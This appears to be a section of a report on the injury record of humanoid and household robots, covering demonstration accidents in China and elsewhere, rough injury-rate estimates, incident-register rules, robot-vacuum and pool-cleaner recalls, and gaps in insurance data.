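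A wheeled robot can still hurt people. A woman in Arizona sued Starship Technologies in July 2026, alleging that one of its delivery robots knocked her to the ground in a parking garage in the autumn of 2023, according to NBC News' *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026).

### What the injury record can show

A serious injury had probably already happened when humanoid makers said in mid-2026 that they knew of none, though it became public only in August. On 12 November 2025, a humanoid at a science museum in Xiangyang, China, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten visit. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026). Her mother said the girl had lived mostly on liquid food for the past six months, according to Sol's *Robô humanoide atinge menina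 no rosto na China* (2026).

The makers may well have told the truth about what they knew, because the company that ran the show had bought the robot from Unitree, and the dispute stayed between the family, the museum and that company for nine months. Whether the injury counts as serious also depends on the definition. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor that uses AI to write its summaries, describes it as serious, but a manufacturer that reserved the word for permanent disability might not.

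A museum official said that the operator, who was steering the robot by remote control, had misjudged the safe distance. Nothing suggests that a simulator exploit was involved. The kick was part of the act, and a robot trained in a perfect simulator would have kicked just as hard. The case is evidence of how badly a humanoid's leg can hurt a small child, and so of how severe the harm from an exploit could be, but not of how often training goes wrong.

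Most of the other reported cases also come from shows. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026) describes a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall that left its planned path in a Chengdu shopping centre in February 2026 and knocked down an elderly spectator, causing soft-tissue bruising. In June a robot performing martial arts in Urumqi kicked a boy in the stomach. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* records what appears to be the same kick and notes that nobody established its exact cause.

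In Linyi in March, a robot's leg hit a boy who had crossed the safety line. An employee of the rental company said that the robot couldn't promptly stop a movement once it had received the command, according to Yicai's *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026). Finishing every movement looks harmless when a robot is in an empty room, but it became dangerous here when a child came within reach.

In October, a Colombian streamer had a humanoid robot perform a preset dance during a live broadcast, and its arm struck him on the back of the head and knocked him over. He wasn't badly hurt. Later in the same session, the robot kicked in the glass door of a display cabinet, possibly because of an operator's error, then fell, shook and shut down, as 快科技's *一人形机器人直播测试出意外* (2026) reports.

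Even a record with no serious injuries at all would leave room for a high injury rate. Sol cites an estimate of about 15,000 installations worldwide in 2025, more than 85% of them in China. Suppose, generously, that each ran near people for half a year, which makes 7,500 robot-years. If nobody had been seriously hurt in that time, the true rate could still be as high as

$$\frac{3}{7{,}500} = \frac{1}{2{,}500} \text{ per robot-year}$$

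with 95% confidence. At that rate, a million household humanoids would seriously injure 400 people a year. One known injury raises the upper limit to about 630.

Long hours of factory work are only limited evidence that a robot is safe in a home. Figure's robot ran for about 1,250 hours in BMW's South Carolina plant, but BMW had put up extra barriers and partitions, according to Salvador. Agility's robots at an auto-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage. Work behind a barrier can reveal whether a robot wears out its own joints, but not whether it would hit a passer-by.

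The fleet is also too new to show much wear. Rachman and colleagues cite about 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026. If the projection holds, most of the humanoids in the world at the end of 2026 will be less than a year old. A physically valid exploit that takes two years to break a robot's ankle would not yet appear in any record.

Each register has its own rules for which incidents it records. The Machine Record's entry *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* rests on a single document from the US workplace-safety regulator. Without an official or court document, this register requires reports from two independent news sites. A robot's kick on a stage, filmed by a crowd, could easily leave enough evidence for an entry, while a finger crushed in a drawer by a home robot seldom would.

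Counting hospital visits would include other cases that have little to do with impact. A woman in Macau went to hospital in March 2026 after a humanoid startled her without touching her, according to CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* (2026). Counting only severe injuries can mislead by leaving cases out. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) describes a study of Amazon warehouses that found 40% fewer severe injuries at robotic sites than at conventional ones, but 77% more non-severe injuries. The researchers linked the extra injuries partly to faster work, not to robots hitting people. A count of severe injuries alone would have shown an improvement and left out the increase in lesser injuries such as strains. A home-robot record limited to serious injuries would similarly include the worst falls but leave out most pinched hands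 and broken crockery.

Cleaning robots have been in homes for much longer, and official notices about them mostly concern batteries. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) recalled about 22,000 Aiper pool-cleaning robots after 17 reports of overheating and one minor fingertip burn, according to WSB-TV. CPSC's *Aiper Seagull Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* lists 19 reports of melting, smoke or fire in another model, five with property damage. CPSC's *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* lists ten reports, nine with property damage, and neither notice records an injury.

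Japan's product-safety agency, NITE (2024), listed two fires near robot vacuum cleaners in one week of reports. One involved a model that had been the subject of a company notice eight months earlier. NITE (2025) listed a third fire, near a cleaner that was charging. Investigators had not yet established the cause of any of the three.

These faults are not simulator exploits, since a charging battery will overheat whatever policy the robot runs. The comparison of expected harm therefore leaves them out, although a fire would do far more damage than the few dollars of scuffed furniture estimated for a vacuum cleaner. They do show how testing can miss a rare flaw. Seventeen reports from 22,000 Aiper robots is about one in 1,300. If a fault affected one robot in 1,300 at random, a test of 100 robots would miss it 93% of the time. The Aiper fault appeared only when someone plugged in the charging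 cord without its adapter, which a careful tester might never do.

Insurers, like engineers, lack data on robot accidents. Luo Sikai, a lawyer, told Yicai that China has almost no claims history for pricing robot insurance, that new models differ greatly from old ones, and that manufacturers may not want to share their data. Police determine fault after a car crash, but robot accidents often have no trusted third party to do so. To tell which kind of exploit caused an injury, an investigator would need the policy, the simulator it trained in, and the robot's force and motor readings from the moment of the accident, none of which appear in news reports.
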